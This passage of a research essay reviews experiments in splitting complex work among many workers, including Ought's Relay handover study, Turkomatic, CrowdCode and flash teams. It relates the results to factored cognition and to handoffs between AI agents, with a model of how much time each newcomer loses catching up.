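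This is the most encouraging result in the paper, though it offers only limited reassurance about oversight. Many of the faults that ruined unsupervised runs are visible to anyone who has the original request and can see the plan. You don't have to know a country's landmarks to notice that three subtasks ask for them. In the same way, an overseer who couldn't follow a proof might still notice that a plan for checking it examined one lemma three times and skipped another. But such an overseer would miss the fault in a plan that looks orderly but divides the problem in a way only a specialist would recognise as wrong. Turkomatic's requesters rarely faced that problem, since they were asking for essays and travel plans.

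The experts' record is harder to interpret. They may have split tasks better because they were more skilled, because they cared more about the result, or because, in a group of five, the same person was likely to see the same plan repeatedly and remember it. People in HCH would resemble the experts in skill and motivation but would have no memory of the rest of the tree. The comparisons were informal and covered only a few tasks, so they can't distinguish between these explanations.

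Turkomatic also showed its workers the wider plan, whereas in factored cognition Ought wants each subtask to be self-contained. Workers returned IKEA chairs even though they could see the plan, so workers who saw only their own subtask might do worse. But workers writing subtasks could assume that the next person would look at the plan, so they had less reason to spell everything out. A rule that each subtask must stand alone might have led them to write "list the professors who head these departments", with the departments attached. Kulkarni and colleagues didn't test such a rule, so the experiment leaves the Factored Cognition Hypothesis open. It does show that workers won't necessarily use context just because it's on the screen. Reading a plan with dozens of subtasks was also a lot of work for the twenty cents they were paid.

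### What a recursive scheme would have to supply

Using language models as the workers would solve part of the problem, since starvation mostly disappears, but models don't automatically know how to split a task either. According to *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026), GPT-5.4 and two open-weight models delegated only sporadically when answering questions about documents too long to read at once. Sometimes they tried to read the whole document anyway, or handed a helper the exact question they had received. Claude Opus 4.6 did somewhat better, assigning ranges of the document to different helpers. The researchers concluded that they had to teach decomposition, and trained a model on examples of it.

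A recursive scheme also needs a rule for when to stop. Gandhi and colleagues limit how many levels deep their agents can delegate and how many steps each can take. Ehrlich and Blackman (2026), in *LCM*, a paper on managing the memory of AI coding agents, wanted to avoid a fixed depth limit. They worried that an agent might hand its entire task to a helper, like a Hugh who passes his question along unchanged. In their system, a helper must state which part of its task it will hand over and which part it will keep before it can delegate further. If it keeps nothing, the software rejects the request with an instruction to do the work itself. Ehrlich and Blackman saw no runaway delegation in their tests.

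They describe the rule as a guarantee that delegation will end, but that seems too strong. A helper could keep a trivial piece and pass on everything difficult, and the next helper could do the same. In Turkomatic, for example, a worker could keep the subtask about the writing utensil and delegate the essay itself. The rule also doesn't apply when an agent divides work among parallel helpers, so it wouldn't prevent two of them from listing the same landmarks.

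Ought's taxonomy of amplification methods suggests giving each task a budget instead. Whoever asks a subquestion decides how much of the remaining budget it may use and gets back whatever is left over. A worker with ten calls left has to think about which pieces are worth one. That would have somewhat discouraged the preference for detail, because a longer list would leave less for each item. A budget can't ensure that the split is good, but it does limit how many calls a bad one can use.

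For the chairs, the crowd needed a way to ask what the requester meant. Turkomatic passed tasks down the tree and solutions back up, but it had no channel for questions. Ought describes an arrangement in which a helper can look at the tasks above its own to settle such points, such as which unit of measurement would be most useful in an answer. This makes tasks less self-contained than factored cognition aims for, but the helper would look only when something was unclear, instead of reading the whole plan every time.

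Ought proposed leaving every part of the tree open to revision, to limit the damage from a bad split near the top. A later worker could improve a split or an answer, and the system would mark everything that depended on it as out of date and send it to someone to recheck. Turkomatic's requester did this by hand. Without a requester, some workers would have to inspect the tree for problems that weren't visible in any single piece, and Ought suggested letting them query the whole tree, for example about how much effort went into each part. It doubted that this would be easy, because people who could understand a huge tree by looking at small pieces of it would already have the ability that the tree was supposed to create.

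Even in a well-designed tree, answers to subquestions would take time to arrive. In the idealised version, they arrive immediately, while the person who asked still has the problem in mind. Pausing the clock during the wait would give that person extra time to think, which defeats the purpose of a short time limit. Ought preferred to have a different worker take over when the answer arrived, so a newcomer would have to pick up half-finished work each time someone asked for help, with only the previous worker's notes to go on.

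## Handing unfinished work to a newcomer

Ought tested this kind of handover between September and November 2018 in an experiment called Relay, based on an idea from Buck Shlegeris, one of the researchers behind iterated amplification. Programmers took ten-minute turns on a hard puzzle, and every player after the first inherited the work of people who had already left.

A player could plan, calculate, write code or tidy the notes and, unlike Turkomatic's workers, didn't have to list subtasks. According to Ought's *Progress update* (2018), the aim was to see which strategies people would come up with if no software forced a structure on them.

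### Forty problems, ten minutes at a time

The puzzles came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that usually require a computer program to solve. A simple one is to count the ways to write one hundred as a sum of at least two positive integers. The first player received only the problem, a shared document for notes and an editor for code. After ten minutes, a second player who had seen none of this took over the document and the code. The relay ended when a player's answer passed the website's automatic check.

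Goldhaber and Evans, who reported the experiment, thought that one of their players working alone would need between 20 and 90 minutes to solve a problem. A ten-minute turn is therefore half the time needed for the easiest problems and a ninth of the time needed for the hardest, and the player has to spend some of that turn reading.

The 103 volunteer programmers started 40 problems, spent about 48 hours on them, and solved four. Of the 40 problems, 25 had chains of more than five people.

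That is twelve hours of work for each solution. At 20 to 90 minutes per problem, programmers working alone would have needed 13 to 60 hours to solve all forty. Goldhaber and Evans had not run a controlled comparison, so they said only that relays of inexperienced players were "probably" less efficient than ordinary work. Players might also have improved with practice.

Another reason not to read much into the four solutions is that many relays may have run out of players. A slightly earlier count by Ought gives 281 turns, or about seven turns (70 minutes) per problem, and a small number of regulars, spread thinly over forty problems, did most of the work. Ought also noted that some participants couldn't have solved these problems under any conditions. Goldhaber later said he couldn't tell whether to blame the choice of problems, the teams or the software.

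### What players found when they arrived

The individual chains are more informative than the total. On a problem called Prize Strings, players built quickly on each other's work and reached the answer within three attempts. Seven people made good progress on Empty Chairs without finishing it. A Scoop of Blancmange had thirteen attempts and counts as unsolved, though the final answer was wrong by only 0.00000001.

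One player later said that the work so far was sometimes easy to follow. At other times it was a ten-page document listing everything people had tried, with no clear next step, and reading it could take the entire ten minutes. The best turns were those with a specific task to do. In a problem about prime numbers, for example, someone had worked out that the program needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime. A newcomer could write that in ten minutes without knowing what the primes were for.

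The primality test is a self-contained subtask in Ought's sense, but it existed only because an earlier player had understood enough of the problem to ask for it. At other times there was no self-contained subtask to hand over. The same player observed that finding a bug often requires understanding both the problem and the program.

Players began to label their notes with square brackets and strike through failed ideas so that the next person could see what to skip. When the notes on Prime Triples Geometric Sequence became a mess, some players spent their turns cleaning them up and writing out next steps. Ought found that people usually needed several attempts before they stopped trying to get as far as possible themselves and concentrated on leaving the next player in a better position.

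The longest relay failed after 41 players had spent a total of almost seven hours on it. The problem was Project Euler's *Step Numbers*. In a step number, each digit differs from the next by exactly one, as in 45656. The players had to count the step numbers below 10⁴⁰ that contain every digit from 0 to 9. Their program tracked which digits a number had used so far, but one line marked the first digit as unused. The mistake was still there when the last player left. Goldhaber and Evans thought it had probably contributed to the failure, and that the ten minutes each player had was too short to find it in a program of that size.

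A small test might have exposed the bug. A ten-digit step number that uses every digit has to run straight up from 0 to 9 or straight down from 9 to 0. Numbers can't begin with 0, so the only one is 9876543210. The faulty program would presumably have missed it, because the 9 appears only at the start. A player who asked for the ten-digit solutions and got none would have known something was wrong without reading the code.

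Ought thought three strategies had helped. One was to write tests for parts of a problem. Another was to spend part of each turn planning the next person's turn, for instance by restating the problem in simpler words. The third was to keep a list of tasks, marking which were ready to do and which were still too vague. Ought said it had not yet learned anything substantial about which strategies were best.

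Ought saw a similar overhead when it did impose a structure. In seven one-hour sessions that year, groups of seven to ten people from AI research organisations divided up questions using software called Mosaic. Most were reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university entrance exam. Participants generally had 90 seconds for each piece. Questions that one person could answer in five to ten minutes took the group at least one to two hours. Ought was confident that the group could learn to answer them reliably with more time and practice. It also came to think that the time limit was making people frantic, and that a better way to keep the pieces small would be to limit the length of each piece's input and output, for example to 400 characters.

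### A formula for the cost of catching up

The player who spent ten minutes reading had run into a limit that Lee and Makridis (2023) describe mathematically in *A Task-Interdependency Model Of Complex Collaboration Towards Human-Centered Crowd Work*. In their model, a task's size is the time an average worker would need to do it alone. Each worker has some time, t, and some expertise, e, which is how much work that person does per minute compared with the average.

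Interdependence, d, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the context cost. A newcomer of average skill must spend d minutes catching up for every minute's worth of work already done. Newcomers can start immediately if d is 0, while catching up takes as long as redoing the work if d is 1. Someone with twice the skill catches up in half the time.

One can measure d by timing a handover. Suppose a worker does half of a ten-minute task in five minutes, and an equally skilled newcomer needs eight minutes for the other half. The newcomer spent three extra minutes catching up on the first worker's five minutes of work, so d is 3/5, or 0.6.

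Lee and Makridis consider a task of size ten and three average workers with five minutes each. If d is 0, the first two finish it. If d is 1, the second worker spends all five minutes catching up and adds nothing, as does every later worker. If d is about 0.38, the second worker reads for 1.9 minutes and works for 3.1. The third has more to read, so they read for 3.1 minutes and work for 1.9, which is just enough to finish the task.

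The paper's general formula contains a misprint. It sets a worker's context time to the larger ("max") of the time needed to catch up and the time available, but it should use the smaller ("min"). With "max", the second worker in the example would read for all five minutes whatever the value of d.

With that corrected, the result for a whole chain follows in two steps. Suppose the workers so far have completed an amount of work W. The next worker spends dW/e minutes catching up and uses the remaining t − dW/e minutes to add new work at rate e. The new total is therefore (1 − d)W + et. Starting from zero and repeating this n times gives the most that n equal workers can complete:

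et(1 − (1 − d)ⁿ)/d

As n grows, (1 − d)ⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches et/d. At that size, catching up takes a worker's whole turn. Hiring more people can't push the total past this limit, but doubling the length of a turn, doubling the workers' expertise, or halving d would each double the limit.

Lee and Makridis prove that when workers differ in skill, a small group of the best can do nearly as much as everyone together. For an undivided task, about (1/d) × ln(1/ε) of them are enough to come within a fraction ε of what the full crowd could do. If d is 0.3 and a loss of 10 per cent is acceptable, that is about eight people, regardless of the crowd's size.

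The order of the workers also matters, because a skilled worker catches up faster. Suppose two people have ten minutes each, one is twice as productive as the other, and d is 0.3. Together they complete 24 minutes' worth of work if the stronger one goes first and 27 if the stronger one goes second.

Lee and Makridis tested the model's prediction that jobs with more coordination should pay more because expertise is worth more in them. American survey data fit this prediction well, with a correlation of 0.77 between coordination and the logarithm of median pay. But this supports the model only indirectly, because jobs that involve planning and supervising might pay well for many other reasons, and Lee and Makridis did not test the ceiling itself.

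### Applying the formula to Relay

Neither Goldhaber and Evans nor Lee and Makridis applied the model to Relay, but a rough value of d can be calculated from an estimate of how long a problem would take one person and the number of ten-minute turns the relay took. If a 40-minute problem took six players, for example, the formula gives a d of about 0.17. For the four problems that Relay players solved, d is roughly 0.10, 0.34, 0.31 and 0.12. The table shows what these values would imply for longer relays of average players, measured in minutes of one person's uninterrupted work.

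| Interdependence (d) | Completed by 5 players | Completed by 10 players | Completed by 41 players | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 41 | 65 | 99 | 100 |
| 0.12 | 39 | 60 | 83 | 83 |
| 0.31 | 27 | 31 | 32 | 32 |
| 0.34 | 26 | 29 | 29 | 29 |

With d at 0.34, a relay could never finish a problem that takes one person half an hour. Ten players would take 100 minutes to do 29 minutes' worth of work, and the next thirty or so would add less than a minute in total. Three of the four ceilings are below 90 minutes, the upper end of the time Goldhaber and Evans expected their problems to take. A relay of ten-minute turns could solve a 90-minute problem only if d were below about 0.11.

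These numbers are rough. The solo times are estimates, and the calculation uses only problems that players solved, which were probably easier to hand over than the other 36. If so, typical ceilings were even lower. But d depends on how well people write notes, and these players were beginners at that.

The calculation suggests that longer turns would help more than extra players. Giving each person thirty minutes instead of ten would triple every ceiling in the table. Even with d at 0.34, a relay could then do about 88 minutes' worth of work. If the model is right, Ought's choice of ten-minute turns may have determined which problems a relay could solve at all.

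### How splitting raises the ceiling

So far, workers have taken turns on a single undivided task. Dividing it into subtasks helps because a worker then has to catch up only on one subtask and any others it depends on. How much this helps depends on what Lee and Makridis call granularity.

Lee and Makridis argue that a measure of granularity should include the reading each subtask requires. For each subtask, they add its size to the sizes of all its prerequisites, the subtasks whose results it builds on. They then divide the size of the whole task by the largest of these sums, whereas the obvious measure divides it by the size of the largest subtask alone. If every link in the task has the same d, the ceiling is et/d multiplied by Lee and Makridis's ratio.

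Consider a program made of ten equal parts. If the parts are independent, granularity is 10, and the ceiling is ten times as high as for the undivided task. If each part builds on the one before, a worker has to understand two parts, and granularity falls to 5. If nine parts are independent but the tenth puts them all together, whoever works on the tenth has to understand the entire program, so granularity is 1 and splitting has not raised the ceiling. The obvious measure would give 10 in all three cases.

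The third program is structured like Turkomatic's plans, in which one worker merged everyone else's results. But the model also allows d to differ from link to link. With d at 0.31, ten-minute turns and average workers, the undivided program has a ceiling of about 32 minutes. If the person assembling the parts needs only a tenth as much context about each of the other nine, the ceiling rises to about 170 minutes. The primality test is such a part, because its user needs to know only that it takes a number and returns yes or no. Goldhaber drew a similar lesson from watching the players. He suggested that anyone planning how to divide a problem should think first about what each piece will return to the person who asked for it.

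### What the formula leaves out

In the model, all work counts as progress. The players in the 41-player relay had done a great deal of work, but one line of it was wrong. An early bug gets harder to find as people build on it, because each newcomer has more code to search. More turns may therefore make things worse, which can't happen in the model.

Uneven skill also limits what the fitted values mean. Lee and Makridis allow for differences in expertise, but the simple formula for n workers assumes equal skill, which Relay's players did not have. A critic of the approach cites one participant's account that some problems were solved by a single player who ignored the notes and did all the work in one turn. If the four solutions came about this way, the number of turns shows only how long it took to reach a player who could solve the problem alone.

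In the model, d is also a fixed property of the task, but players can lower it by spending part of their turn writing better notes. Suppose d starts at 0.31 and players halve it by spending three of their ten minutes tidying up. The ceiling rises from 32 minutes to 45, but the tidy relay starts out behind and doesn't overtake the untidy one until the seventh player, which is about when the average relay ended. Players who expected the relay to end soon had little reason to tidy up.

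### What notes can carry

*Handoff Debt* (KC and Budathoki, 2026) compared good notes with bad ones, which Relay didn't do, in a similar setting with AI coding agents. KC and Budathoki had an agent start on 75 real software problems and interrupted it at fixed moments, such as just after its first edit, which left 181 half-finished pieces of work. A second agent took over each one with the code alone, or with the code plus a full log of the first agent's actions, a written summary, or a structured note that included the files changed and the tests run.

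All three kinds of record greatly reduced the number of steps needed to finish the work. When the model Qwen took over from another copy of itself, it needed a median of 99 steps with only the code, 41 with the full log, 53 with a summary and 55 with a structured note. Qwen's success rate improved less, from 46 per cent with only the code to between 51 and 53 per cent with a record. About a third of the interrupted programs already worked, so some of these successes only required the agent not to break anything. On programs that did not already work, the best kind of record raised the three models' success rates from between 14 and 24 per cent to between 24 and 28 per cent.

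These agents could keep going until they had rediscovered what they needed, so poor notes mostly meant extra steps. A Relay player had to stop after ten minutes, so halving the effort of catching up could decide whether they contributed anything. KC and Budathoki also found that takeovers required the most effort when the first agent had just failed a test and started on a repair, because the files alone don't show what failed or why the code changed, a problem similar to the one Relay's 41st player had.

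People can pass on knowledge well in some settings. In *Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations* (Tessler, Madeano and colleagues, 2021), eighty people in ten chains of eight played simple video games with unexplained rules. Each person had two lives per game and then wrote a message for the next player. The message box already contained the previous player's text, which they could edit, and part of their pay depended on how well the next player did. On most games, the chains reached the same level as people who played alone with unlimited lives, and used about as many lives to do so.

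The people who played alone came from an earlier study on a different recruitment site, so this is a loose comparison. It also counts lives and leaves out reading time. The result is still far better than Relay's, probably because of what the players handed over. Every player started each game from the beginning and needed only a few facts about it, such as which blocks are deadly. The median message grew from two sentences in the first generation to six in the eighth, so the model's context cost stayed small however much earlier players had learned. A Relay player inherited a half-built program, which got longer with every turn.

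Weak players also did less harm in the games than in Relay. Tessler and colleagues found that someone who played badly tended to change the message less, so the next player still received the earlier advice and could do well again. In Relay, a weak player's mistakes stayed in the code.

### Summaries of summaries

Language models do not match this human result in a similar experiment. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, built 56 small text games with hidden rules. In one of them, the player sees two dials, two buttons and four lamps, and must discover that two of the lamps show how to set the dials. An agent that knows nothing almost always fails to reach the goal in one life. An agent that receives a 300-character statement of the rules usually succeeds, so a note of that length can hold everything a player needs.

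Liu compared one agent that played eight lives and remembered them all with a chain of eight agents that each played one life and left a 300-character note. All six models did worse in the chain. By the eighth agent, most chains had reached the level a single agent reached after about four lives.

The chain differs from the single agent in several ways, so Liu ran two more versions to separate their effects. In one, each new agent received the complete record of every earlier life instead of a note. In the other, each agent still played with only a 300-character note, but the note's writer could read the complete record first. The table gives the scores of an OpenAI model, gpt-6.1-sol, on the ten games where its chain had lost the most.

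| What the next player receives | What the note is based on | Average score out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 300-character note | The previous note and one life | 1.65 |
| 300-character note | The record of all lives so far | 3.47 |
| The record of all lives so far | No note | 4.29 |
| Its own memory (one agent throughout) | No note | 4.24 |

A newcomer with the complete record did as well as the agent it replaced. Performance fell when the record was shortened to 300 characters, and most of the loss came from writing each note from the previous one rather than from the record. Picking the ten worst games exaggerates the effect, but across all 56 games, letting the writer see the record still recovered about 60 per cent of what this model lost.

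Liu's explanation is that a note contains conclusions. If a rule takes several lives to work out, the early players have only puzzling observations, which they leave out because they can't tell which ones matter. The next player then can't combine those observations with new ones. Consistent with this, chains lost almost nothing on games the model could work out within two lives. The two strongest models lost the most on games the weaker ones could barely learn even with full memory, so better models may only move the problem to harder tasks.

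Mistakes in the notes tended to last. When a note stated a rule wrongly, gpt-6.1-sol corrected it in the next note only 16 per cent of the time, and the stronger gpt-6-astra 20 per cent. Such errors were rare, at around 5 per cent of the facts in later notes, but one can persist through many handovers, as Relay's bug did.

Changing the instructions for writing notes made little difference. On the ten hardest-hit games, chains scored 1.98 when Liu asked gpt-6.1-sol to revise the inherited note, as the human players had done, and 1.57 when Liu asked it to keep a ledger of what was confirmed, ruled out and still open. The ordinary request scored 1.65. Allowing notes of 1,500 characters helped much more, raising the score to 3.83, probably because there was room for observations as well as conclusions.

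This casts some doubt on the idea that Relay's players mainly needed better note-taking habits. Labels and task lists make it easier to find what earlier players understood, but they can't supply insights that nobody has had yet. Liu recommends keeping the full record and writing every summary from it. That is practical for a language model, which can read eight short games in moments. For a person with ten minutes, reading the full record may take up the whole turn. A relay of people could instead have some players only reread everything and rewrite the notes, with more than ten minutes to do it.

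## Tasks that need the whole in view or a plan that changes

Relay's players knew what they were looking for, the problem stayed the same throughout, and a website showed when they had solved it. Many tasks lack some of these advantages. The requester may be unable to say exactly what they want, or the evidence may be in documents that no single worker reads. The parts may have to fit together, or the plan may need to change halfway through. Crowdsourcing researchers have run into each of these difficulties and tried different remedies.

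### When the requester can't say exactly what they want

Suppose you have drafted a paragraph for a blog and want a stranger to improve it. You know who will read it, what it should achieve and how you like to sound, but little of that is on the page. Explaining this could take longer than rewriting the paragraph yourself. In *Communicating Context to the Crowd for Complex Writing Tasks*, Salehi, Teevan and colleagues (2017) tested whether short, structured messages could convey enough of this context.

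Study 1 of *Communicating Context to the Crowd for Complex Writing Tasks* began with 66 mediocre paragraphs and tried five ways of adding context, according to 2021 notes on the paper from 1cademy, a shared learning site. The requester could name the paragraph's main problem, highlight the text that needed work, answer general questions, answer specific questions, or write free-form comments and edits.

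The best method depended on how good the draft was. According to 1cademy's notes on the paper's *Practical implications* (2021), naming the main problem raised scores the most for poor paragraphs, while highlighting and specific questions helped least. Highlighting and specific questions keep the requester close to the existing wording, which doesn't help much if the paragraph makes the wrong point. For average paragraphs, the five methods helped by similar amounts, though Salehi and colleagues recommend highlighting for later drafts.

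A little communication could make good paragraphs worse. This may be because workers asked to improve something will change something, and a brief message about one fault doesn't cover what to leave alone. Soylent's overeager workers damaged sentences in much the same way.

Requesters didn't always send the most useful message either. Torres (2021) notes in *Free Form Comment and edit* that free-form comments are attached to particular text, which makes complicated points easier to explain. But requesters who could write anything often made small corrections and never mentioned the major problem. In a second study, seven researchers gave feedback by all five methods and rated the effort. The methods that took more effort were not always more helpful, according to 1cademy's notes on *Study 2* (2021).

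Salehi and colleagues then built a workflow around these findings. Researchers who tried it spent an average of 10.6 minutes on the task, and all of them said they would use it again for writing such as a blog post. According to 1cademy's notes on the *Result*, they found that the paragraph's content matched what they would have written, but its style did not. Many people could write a paragraph themselves in that time. The mismatch in style suggests a limit to what better messages can do, since people can often recognise their own style without being able to describe it.

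### When the evidence is spread across documents

Crowds can also fail at a question that is clear. In *Dropping the Baton*, Li, Manns and colleagues (2019) gave workers fifteen fictional intelligence reports and asked where a group of terrorists planned to set off a bomb (the New York Stock Exchange). The mystery came from a training exercise for professional analysts. Ten of the reports were relevant, and the other five described similar plots and were included to mislead.

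The researchers chose this mystery because a crowd had already failed to solve it. In *CrowdIA* (Li, Luther and North, 2018), unsupervised crowds solved two mysteries and came one step short on this one. The follow-up used a similar workflow and 325 workers from Mechanical Turk to find out where things went wrong. The work had five steps:

1. Three workers rate each report for relevance, and the majority decides whether to keep it.
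2. One worker extracts the important facts as short sentences, and another corrects them.
3. Three workers tag each fact with any possible target it mentions. The software collects the facts about each place into a profile.
4. Three workers judge the profiles, and the likeliest target goes forward.
5. One worker writes up the case for that target, and another reviews it.

Every worker also received the names of the four terrorists, the type of explosive, and the date and time of the attack.

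In one version of the experiment, each worker in the first step read a single report. Most of those who read the report about the Stock Exchange rated it irrelevant, probably because it referred to one of the terrorists by an alias, and only a different report revealed whose alias it was. A report's relevance can depend on another report, much as the meaning of a figurative phrase in a film review can depend on the rest of the review. Hiring more voters wouldn't have helped much, because they would all have lacked the same information.

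So nobody in the second step extracted any facts about the Stock Exchange, and the eight places profiled in the third step did not include it. Workers in the fourth step therefore had no way to choose the right answer. They picked an apartment in Queens where two of the terrorists lived under false names, and "USA" was a close second.

There was also a second error. One of the terrorists owned a carpet shop, and a worker in the second step wrote that he was going to pick up a carpet (actually explosives), when he was the one selling it. The mistake remained in the final write-up, which contained only one of the six key facts. When the researchers gave the writers in the last step a correct profile instead, the write-up contained all six.

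Li and colleagues tested whether it would help to give each worker more to read, either three reports or all fifteen. In later steps, workers saw one, three or all of the facts or profiles.

| | One item per worker | Three items | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant reports kept, out of 10 | 7 | 9 | 10 |
| Misleading reports kept, out of 5 | 2 | 1 or 3 (the paper gives both) | 4 |
| Relevant reports ignored completely when extracting facts | 0 | 3 | 5 |
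| Facts extracted | 16 | 12 | 7 |
| Final answer | The apartment in Queens | New York State | Springfield, Virginia |

With more context, workers kept the Stock Exchange report, but the clue was lost one step later, when nobody extracted the crucial fact from it. People with more to read skipped whole reports and put less effort into explaining their decisions. In the first step, two of the three people who read all fifteen reports gave thirty low-effort explanations between them, such as a single word of approval. The last column depends on very few workers, so it is better evidence that overload can happen than of how often it does.

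Choosing which reports to show together is also difficult. The researchers' software grouped reports that mentioned the same names and places, and put each report in only one group. This can work for an alias, because the alias appears in both reports, but it would miss a connection between two reports with no names or places in common. Showing every pair of the fifteen reports to some worker would take at least 35 groups of three instead of five, because there are 105 pairs and each group covers only three. Each report would have to appear in at least seven groups. Finding a clue that depended on three reports at once could require all 455 possible groups.

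Later workers sometimes repaired earlier mistakes. Some recognised that the carpet was a cover for explosives, and others ruled out implausible targets. But most accepted what they received, whereas professional analysts usually go back to the raw material to check it. Li and colleagues proposed letting workers report poor input and send it back to the previous step. They also suggested working backwards from the finished analysis to look for gaps. Either might have helped here, since a worker in the fourth step could have noticed that none of the targets was convincing. But that worker still wouldn't have known which discarded reports to reopen.

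### When the parts have to fit each other

A computer program is hard to split up more because the pieces have to fit together than because information is hard to find. One function (a named section of code that does a particular job) may call another, so whoever writes the first has to know what the second takes in and gives back. *Microtask Programming* (LaToza, Towne and colleagues, 2014) introduced CrowdCode, a system that divides programming into tasks of a few minutes, each limited to one function or one test.

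CrowdCode's software creates tasks in response to what workers do, rather than working from a fixed list. A worker who needs something done elsewhere describes it in plain English, and another worker searches for an existing function that does it. If none exists, someone else writes a description of a new function. When a worker changes what a function takes in, the software creates a task for every function that calls it and for every test of it.

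Debugging is particularly hard to divide, because a fault may show up several functions away from its cause. In CrowdCode, a worker who suspects that another function is returning the wrong value can type in the value it should return and rerun the tests. When the worker submits the task, the software turns the correction into a new test for the other function. That test fails, and finding out why becomes a self-contained task for a new worker.

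LaToza and colleagues had the client, the person requesting the program, choose its data types in advance instead of leaving them to the crowd. Data types are agreed formats for information, such as how to represent a checkers board. The researchers thought that choosing good ones required an understanding of the whole program, which no worker would have. Changing one data type could also force changes to every function that used it.

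Twelve participants used CrowdCode to program the rules of checkers, working for a little over an hour each. They produced 480 lines of code and 61 tests but didn't finish the game. Some liked having less to keep in mind, while others found the missing information a burden. They used a group chat to socialise and to clarify the rules of checkers, but the software did most of the coordinating.

One kind of mistake caused serious trouble because workers had no way to correct it. Some people who described new functions gave the wrong data type, such as plain text where the client had defined a special format. The people writing tests for those functions couldn't ask for a change, so they had to use the wrong type. LaToza and colleagues concluded that workers must be able to correct anything other workers produce.

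A later version added reviews and more ways to report problems. In a second paper, *Microtask Programming*, LaToza, Di Lecce and colleagues had two groups, fourteen developers in all, spend five hours building the core of a drawing program from a client request that described four functions. The developers completed 1,008 microtasks and wrote 490 lines of program code and 2,920 lines of tests. Neither group finished, though one came close. Its program needed 13 lines edited or added to pass the researchers' tests, compared with 102 for the other group's.

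The developers spent 44 hours on the tasks they submitted, producing about 11 lines of program code and 66 lines of tests an hour. Reviewing took 37 per cent of the time. People also had to learn each kind of task. The median time was about five and a half minutes for someone's first task of a kind and one and a half minutes for later ones. The experiment didn't compare the developers with ordinary programmers, and LaToza and colleagues didn't expect to match ordinary programmers' efficiency. They wanted to make it possible for people with only a few minutes to contribute.

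Some of the extra work came from how the researchers had divided the task. One developer wrote a function and another listed its tests from the same description, which they sometimes understood differently. For example, one test involved a rectangle drawn after another rectangle, and a developer reported that the previous shape mattered only for freehand drawing. The first group misread the specifications eleven times and the second group once. The division also helped, because many disagreements showed up as reported problems or failed tests. If a single developer had written both the function and its tests, the same misreading could have ended up in both, and the tests would have passed.

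The developers who listed tests also had little reason to keep their lists short. Reviewers rated them on thoroughness, and other people had to write the tests, so the lists grew long and repetitive. Turkomatic's voters had favoured long lists of subtasks for a similar reason.

One remedy is to divide the task differently, so that the code and the test that must agree with it stay with one person. In *Large-Scale Microtask Programming* (2020), a developer given a single microtask chooses one thing a function should do, writes a test for it, writes the code and fixes any faults. This is much less work than writing the entire function. The telecommunications company NTT tried this approach on a real project. Its developers implemented and tested 8,000 lines of code, a much larger program than the earlier groups attempted, though they needed time to get used to the method.

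These experiments reveal less about programs whose design has to change. CrowdCode can notify every affected worker when a function's inputs change, but in the drawing experiment this happened only twice in one group and never in the other. The client had already fixed the main functions and the data types. When the design is this stable, workers need little effort to pick up the context, as in Relay's primality test.

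### When the plan has to change midway

Retelny, Valentine and Bernstein (2018) argue in *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough* that crowdsourcing workflows constrain complex work because they specify it before it starts. In complex projects, situations are unpredictable and goals evolve, so people need to adapt in ways nobody has listed beforehand.

A team designing an app for splitting restaurant bills might follow a workflow in which they build a prototype, test it with users, and then fix whatever the users disliked. If the test shows that people don't mind splitting bills but hate asking friends to pay them back, the sensible response is to design a different app, but the next step in the workflow is to adjust the buttons. The workflow's designers could add a branch for this case, but they would have to anticipate it, and the next surprise would need another branch.

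According to 1cademy's notes on the paper's *Implications for Future Design* (2021), the structure that workflows enforce remained important, and future systems must balance it with flexibility. The same three researchers had already helped produce some of the best evidence that a workflow can be useful even to experts.

That evidence comes from flash teams, small groups of specialists that a requester hires online for a project lasting about a day. *Expert Crowdsourcing with Flash Teams* (Retelny, Robaszkiewicz and colleagues, 2014) describes software that links their tasks into a plan. The plan specifies each task's input, output and required expertise, and names a "directly responsible individual" who coordinates the people on that task and makes sure it gets done. For example, to turn a rough sketch into a working app, a designer draws a mock-up, a researcher looks for usability problems,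 the designer revises the mock-up, a developer builds a prototype, the researcher tests it on users, and the developer fixes the problems found.

Flash teams took on far larger jobs than typical microtasks. Nine teams together built a website for online courses, including three animated lessons, in 19 hours and 20 minutes of active work for about $3,800.

To test whether the plan mattered, the researchers hired 22 experts, divided them into six teams, and asked each team to build a party-planning app from the same sketch. Three teams received the workflow. The other three had the same software but had to organise the work themselves.

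| | With a workflow | Self-managed |
|---|---|---|
| Hours worked by each team | 11:02, 13:52, 14:13 | 14:30, 27:30, 29:20 |
| Average hours worked | 13:02 | 23:47 |
| Average cost | $264 | $455 |

Even the slowest team with a workflow worked fewer hours than the fastest team without one. This gave a p-value of 0.05, the lowest possible here because there are only twenty ways to divide six teams into two groups of three. The researchers judged the quality of all six apps to be good enough.

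The self-managed teams were free to adapt their plans, but they mostly used this freedom badly. People waiting for a colleague invented work to fill the time. Some teams ran user tests on the mock-up, though such tests are meant to assess a finished product, and then never evaluated the prototype. One team hardly coordinated and found the experience extremely frustrating.

The task suited a workflow, so this result doesn't refute the later argument. Designers have an established procedure for turning a sketch into an app, the researchers knew it before they started, and the goal stayed the same. In the bill-splitting example, a team following the plan might have finished sooner but built an app that nobody wanted.

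Flash teams also had more freedom than workers on Mechanical Turk. The requester could pause a project and change the plan, and the person responsible for a task could ask for more help or a new specialist. One team brought in an expert on connecting apps to Facebook after discovering that it needed one. People could also start a task before the previous one was finished, so they could discuss problems while there was still time to fix them.

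Pay may have mattered too. The teams in the experiment earned an hourly wage, so they could help a colleague or question the plan without losing money. Piecework makes this difficult. *Examining Crowd Work and Gig Work Through The Historical Lens of Piecework* (Alkhatib, Bernstein and Levi, 2017) found that piecework was historically limited to tasks that employers could easily measure and evaluate. Between 1938 and 1942, the share of metalworkers on piecework rose from 11 to 60 per cent, but by 1961 it had fallen to 8 per cent. One explanation for the decline is that the quality of some work has too many dimensions to judge piece by piece. For example, a worker who notices that a plan is wrong may save a project without producing anything an employer could count.

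Later researchers extended flash teams into flash organisations, which can reorganise themselves as the work goes on, and used them for product design, software development and making a game. These projects show that people hired online can do complex work together, but not how much the freedom to reorganise contributed.

### Who can change the plan

The case against workflows applies to splits fixed in advance and doesn't rule out decomposition in general. Nobody listed CrowdCode's 1,008 microtasks before the developers began, and each was small enough to finish in minutes. HCH isn't a fixed workflow either.

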